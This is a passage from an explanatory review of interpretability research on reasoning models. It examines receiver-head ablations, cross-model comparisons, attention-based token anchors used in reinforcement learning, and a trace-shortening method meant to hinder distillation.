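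That inference needs a control for sentence category. Bogdan and colleagues had already shown that a simple classifier can read a sentence's category from activations. Since plans and doubts have higher importance on average, a probe could predict importance better than chance by detecting only those categories.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, checked for this using a different definition of importance. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the right answer once they removed it. Their probes predicted a step's importance correctly about 80% of the time or more across five models, including the 14B model from *Thought Anchors*. Keyword-based categories such as planning and verification correlated only weakly with the probes' predictions, and an attempt to sort the important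 steps by function was inconclusive.

Deleting a plan can understate its effect on later reasoning, though. If someone deleted sentence 13 from the hexadecimal trace but kept the conversion that follows, the model could still arrive at 19, because the plan had already led to that conversion.

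## Does the model need its receiver heads, and do other models have them?

Attention weights show where a head attends, but not whether the model depends on that head. Bogdan and colleagues tested this by ablating (disabling) receiver heads and measuring how much the model's accuracy fell. Their figures in this section come from the June 2025 version of the paper.

### The ablation experiment

The experiment used 32 MATH problems that the intact 14B Qwen model solved between 10% and 90% of the time. The model attempted each problem 16 times. An attempt counted as wrong if it reached no answer within 16,384 tokens. (The paper also writes this limit as 2¹⁶, which is 65,536, but its results use the lower figure.)

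Bogdan and colleagues disabled the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest average kurtosis, then compared the result with disabling the same number of other heads. Receiver heads in this model are more common in late layers, so comparison heads chosen from the whole model could have had a different effect just because more of them were in early layers. To avoid this, the control disabled the same number of heads in each layer as the main condition, chosen at random from that layer's other heads.

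| Heads disabled | Share of all heads | Accuracy without receiver heads (95% CI) | Accuracy without control heads (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64.1% (56.0 to 72.1) | 64.1% (56.0 to 72.1) |
| 128 | 7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| 256 | 13% | 48.8% (39.3 to 58.3) | 52.7% (43.0 to 62.5) |
| 512 | 27% | 27.7% (17.2 to 38.2) | 37.3% (27.5 to 47.1) |

At 512 heads, the difference between receiver heads and controls was statistically significant (t(31) = 2.55, p = .02). The two confidence intervals overlap, but the test compares the conditions problem by problem, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty. The t value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 17 points for the 9.6-point gap. Receiver heads therefore probably matter more than their neighbours, but how much more is very uncertain.

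Excluding unfinished attempts instead of counting them as wrong gave almost the same result, 29% against 39% (p = .02). The change is so small that only about one attempt in 20 can have run out of tokens, so the damaged model mostly failed by giving wrong answers rather than by running out of tokens.

At 512 heads, the matched control includes some of the top 512 heads in some late layers, because more than half of the heads in those layers are in the top 512. If 24 of a layer's 40 heads are in the top 512, for example, the control must also disable 24, but only 16 others remain. Bogdan and colleagues disabled the heads with the lowest kurtosis in such layers, so in this example eight heads would be disabled in both conditions. This overlap makes the conditions more alike, so it is more likely to have shrunk the gap between them than to have created it.

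### What the result means for a small set of heads

Most of the accuracy loss came from disabling so many heads, regardless of kind. Disabling 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, and disabling 512 control heads lowered it by 26.8, about three quarters as much. The proportion was nearly the same at 256 heads, with losses of 15.3 and 11.4 points. Bogdan and colleagues call the drop at 256 heads small, although it is roughly a fifth of the model's original accuracy.

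The paper's analyses of sentences use far fewer heads than the ablation removes. The comparison of sentence categories uses 16, which is 3% of the 512 ablated. The ablation supports the broad claim that ranking heads by kurtosis gives some information about which ones matter, but it does not show that the model needs the few at the top. It also does not show that the model can do without them, because the baseline's confidence interval is 16 points wide and a loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

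Bogdan and colleagues suggest that small ablations may have little effect because long traces, some over 10,000 tokens, give the model many chances to repair its errors. Even the intact model had to correct its first answer in the hexadecimal example. A model with disabled heads might make more mistakes and still recover from most, in which case final accuracy would understate what the heads contribute.

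Redundancy is another possible reason. If several heads do similar work, disabling some of them may have little effect until most are gone, even if the work itself matters. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which removes heads cumulatively from several base models, suggests that a 14B model can compensate for lost heads better than smaller ones.

Even the significant result at 512 heads does not show why receiver heads matter. Disabling a head removes everything it does, not just its attention to broadcasting sentences. A head with very high kurtosis may still attend mostly to nearby text, and losing that local attention might explain the drop in accuracy. The experiment also had no comparison task that required little reasoning, so the heads could be important for writing coherent text or doing arithmetic, with no special role in organising a long argument.

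An independent researcher measured how disabling heads changed the counterfactual importance of each kind of sentence. Disabling receiver heads roughly doubled the importance of planning sentences and reduced that of computation sentences, but disabling random heads also made planning more important. The test covered one problem with 12 rollouts, too few for reliable estimates, so it adds little evidence either way. Disabling receiver heads in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, had no significant effect.

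### Are receiver heads peculiar to reasoning models?

Bogdan and colleagues also gave the reasoning model's traces to Qwen-14B, the base model before DeepSeek's training on reasoning text. They identified the top 16 heads in each model separately and ranked the sentences by receiver-head score. The highest-ranked sentences received about 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model, while lower-ranked sentences received less.

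In this comparison, reasoning training appears to sharpen a pattern that the base model already has. But Bogdan and colleagues call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous", because they found no such difference for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The Llama model had the same kind of training, so it should show the difference too if that training generally sharpened receiver heads. The base model was also reading text written by another model, which may have affected its attention.

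The 1.8 figure does not show whether the two models favour the same sentences, because Bogdan and colleagues sorted the sentences separately for each model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* tested this with a different pair, a 7B reasoning model and the small general-purpose model Llama-3.2-3B. It ran both models on 128 of the reasoning model's traces and scored the sentences using each model's own receiver heads. It then repeated the comparison after the Llama model had trained on the reasoning model's traces.

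| Traces | Rank correlation before training | Rank correlation after training | Top-five overlap before | Top-five overlap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | .70 | .78 | .33 | .41 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | .67 | .71 | .23 | .31 |

Each overlap figure is the number of sentences in both top fives divided by the number in either. A value of .33 means that the models typically shared two or three of their top five. Most of the agreement existed before the Llama model was trained on any of the traces, which is evidence that non-reasoning models also pick out these sentences.

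Position may account for some of this agreement. *Hiding in Plain Sight* improves on the original procedure by subtracting the average attention profile of all heads before calculating kurtosis, so a trend common to every head does not affect which heads it selects. But it scores sentences with the attention values from before the subtraction, which still contain that trend. The comparison does not include randomly chosen heads, which would show how much agreement to expect from position alone.

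Comparing one model before and after training shows more directly what the training adds. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) looks for heads that are active in a model's reasoning circuits after training but not before, then sets the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero. It concludes that training strengthens specific heads. It does not select heads by whether their attention is concentrated on a few sentences, so these heads may or may not be receiver heads.

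### Where the heads are

In the 14B Qwen model, average kurtosis rises through the layers and is especially high for some heads near the end. This could be because the model uses receiver heads to apply earlier plans and conclusions to its next words, since late layers are closest to the output. But Bogdan and colleagues found no such trend in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so receiver heads are not concentrated in late layers in every reasoning model.

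*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* found a sharper contrast using 100 responses to grade-school mathematics problems. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, kurtosis rose steeply in the second half of the network, and the receiver heads were mostly in late layers. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, a non-reasoning model, the receiver heads were mostly in early layers. Because the study used a fixed 1% cutoff, its results can be used to compare where the heads are but not how many each model has.

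The models also differ in ways other than reasoning. Google made Gemma and Alibaba made Qwen, and Gemma-3-4B-IT was separately trained to follow instructions. The study also did not match trace lengths. Across the two studies, both Qwen models have late receiver heads, while the Llama reasoning model does not. Model family would explain this pattern at least as well as reasoning training, though four models are too few to tell.

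### Heads found by other criteria

Research on receiver heads is part of a longer line of work on heads that carry information between reasoning steps. Bogdan and colleagues place receiver heads alongside "iteration heads", which Vivien Cabannes and colleagues described in 2024 in a study of how transformers do chain-of-thought reasoning. Later groups have selected heads by how much they attend to the reasoning, or by how far back they attend.

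In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how models use a finished reasoning trace when they write the answer. In three distilled R1 models, they picked the ten heads in which answer tokens attended most to the reasoning, and called them Reasoning-Focus Heads. Most were in the middle layers, and they overlapped little with induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and retrieval heads, which fetch details from long texts.

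As the model writes its answer, the attention of Reasoning-Focus Heads typically moves forward through the reasoning. This appears on a plot as a diagonal line, while a receiver head produces vertical stripes. The diagonals often end near words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the model starts to check its work or try another solution. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the three models, Reasoning-Focus Heads cluster in layers 8 to 16, but receiver heads show no clear trend. The two criteria probably select largely different heads.

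A single head can sometimes help explain a mistake. In one problem, a model wrote "C is 0" without justification and then dropped the constant term, −24, from an otherwise correct simplification. Attention averaged over all heads fell mostly on nearby words, but one Reasoning-Focus Head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model confused the missing r³ term with the constant. This is plausible, but they did not disable the head to see whether the mistake disappeared.

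Their causal test replaced the model's activations as a whole at a key reasoning token with those from a similar question that had a different answer. This moved the model's preference up to about halfway towards the other answer. The effect passed from the reasoning to the answer in roughly the same middle layers that contain the Reasoning-Focus Heads. The test shows that the answer depends on the reasoning, but not that it depends on those particular heads.

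Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, sorted the heads of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, by how far back they attended on average. They worked with tokens rather than sentences. The 30% of heads that attended furthest back repeatedly attended to a few "anchor" tokens. These often came at or just after a "preplan" token, where heads that normally attend to nearby text suddenly attended further back. The preplan token opens a new step, and the anchor carries that step's main content.

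Li and colleagues compared these long-reach heads with receiver heads in the same model. The tokens that received the most attention from each set matched 61% of the time, compared with 22% by chance. This is further evidence that base models contain receiver heads. It also suggests that kurtosis is less essential, because choosing heads that attend to distant text finds many of the same tokens.

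To test whether anchor tokens matter, Li and colleagues replaced individual tokens with other likely ones and let the model continue. In 87% of trials, replacing an anchor changed the later text more than replacing a low-attention token did, but the average difference was moderate. Word overlap between the new and original continuations averaged 0.53 after replacing an anchor and 0.63 after replacing a low-attention token.

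### Practical uses of attention scores

Li and colleagues used the anchor and preplan tokens to improve reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a problem and learns from the correct ones. The standard method gives every token in an answer the same credit. They gave 1.5 times the usual credit to selected tokens, including the 40% that received the most attention from later text.

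| Tokens given extra credit | Countdown number puzzles, 4B model | Average of five mathematics tests, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 39.4% |
| Random tokens | 55.0% | 39.6% |
| Tokens the model was least sure of | 57.7% | 40.1% |
| Anchor tokens | 60.4% | 42.1% |
| Anchor tokens, with some credit shared with preplan tokens | 63.1% | 43.2% |

Giving extra credit to the 40% of tokens with the lowest scores did not improve results in mathematics. Attention therefore seems useful for identifying which parts of an answer to reinforce. But the gains do not depend on receiver heads, because Li and colleagues chose heads by their reach and sampled them from five layers in the middle third of the network. Selecting 40% of all tokens is also a much looser criterion than picking a handful of sentences.

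*Hiding in Plain Sight*, first posted in April 2026, makes more direct use of receiver heads. Its method is meant to let a company publish readable reasoning traces that are less useful for training a rival model. After the original model has answered, the method deletes some of the sentences that appear to guide the reasoning. The answer stays the same, so the original model loses no accuracy.

In several tests, models trained on the shortened traces learned less than models trained on complete ones, and the gap generally grew with the number of deletions. But the method did not weaken models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and it had no meaningful effect on the smallest Llama model in mathematics. Another language model also rated the shortened traces as harder to follow.

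Removing random sentences did less harm to learning, but this difference could come entirely from the categories of sentences the method chooses rather than from the broadcasting scores. The method selects expressions of doubt first, then plans, then checks, and uses the scores only to rank sentences within each category.
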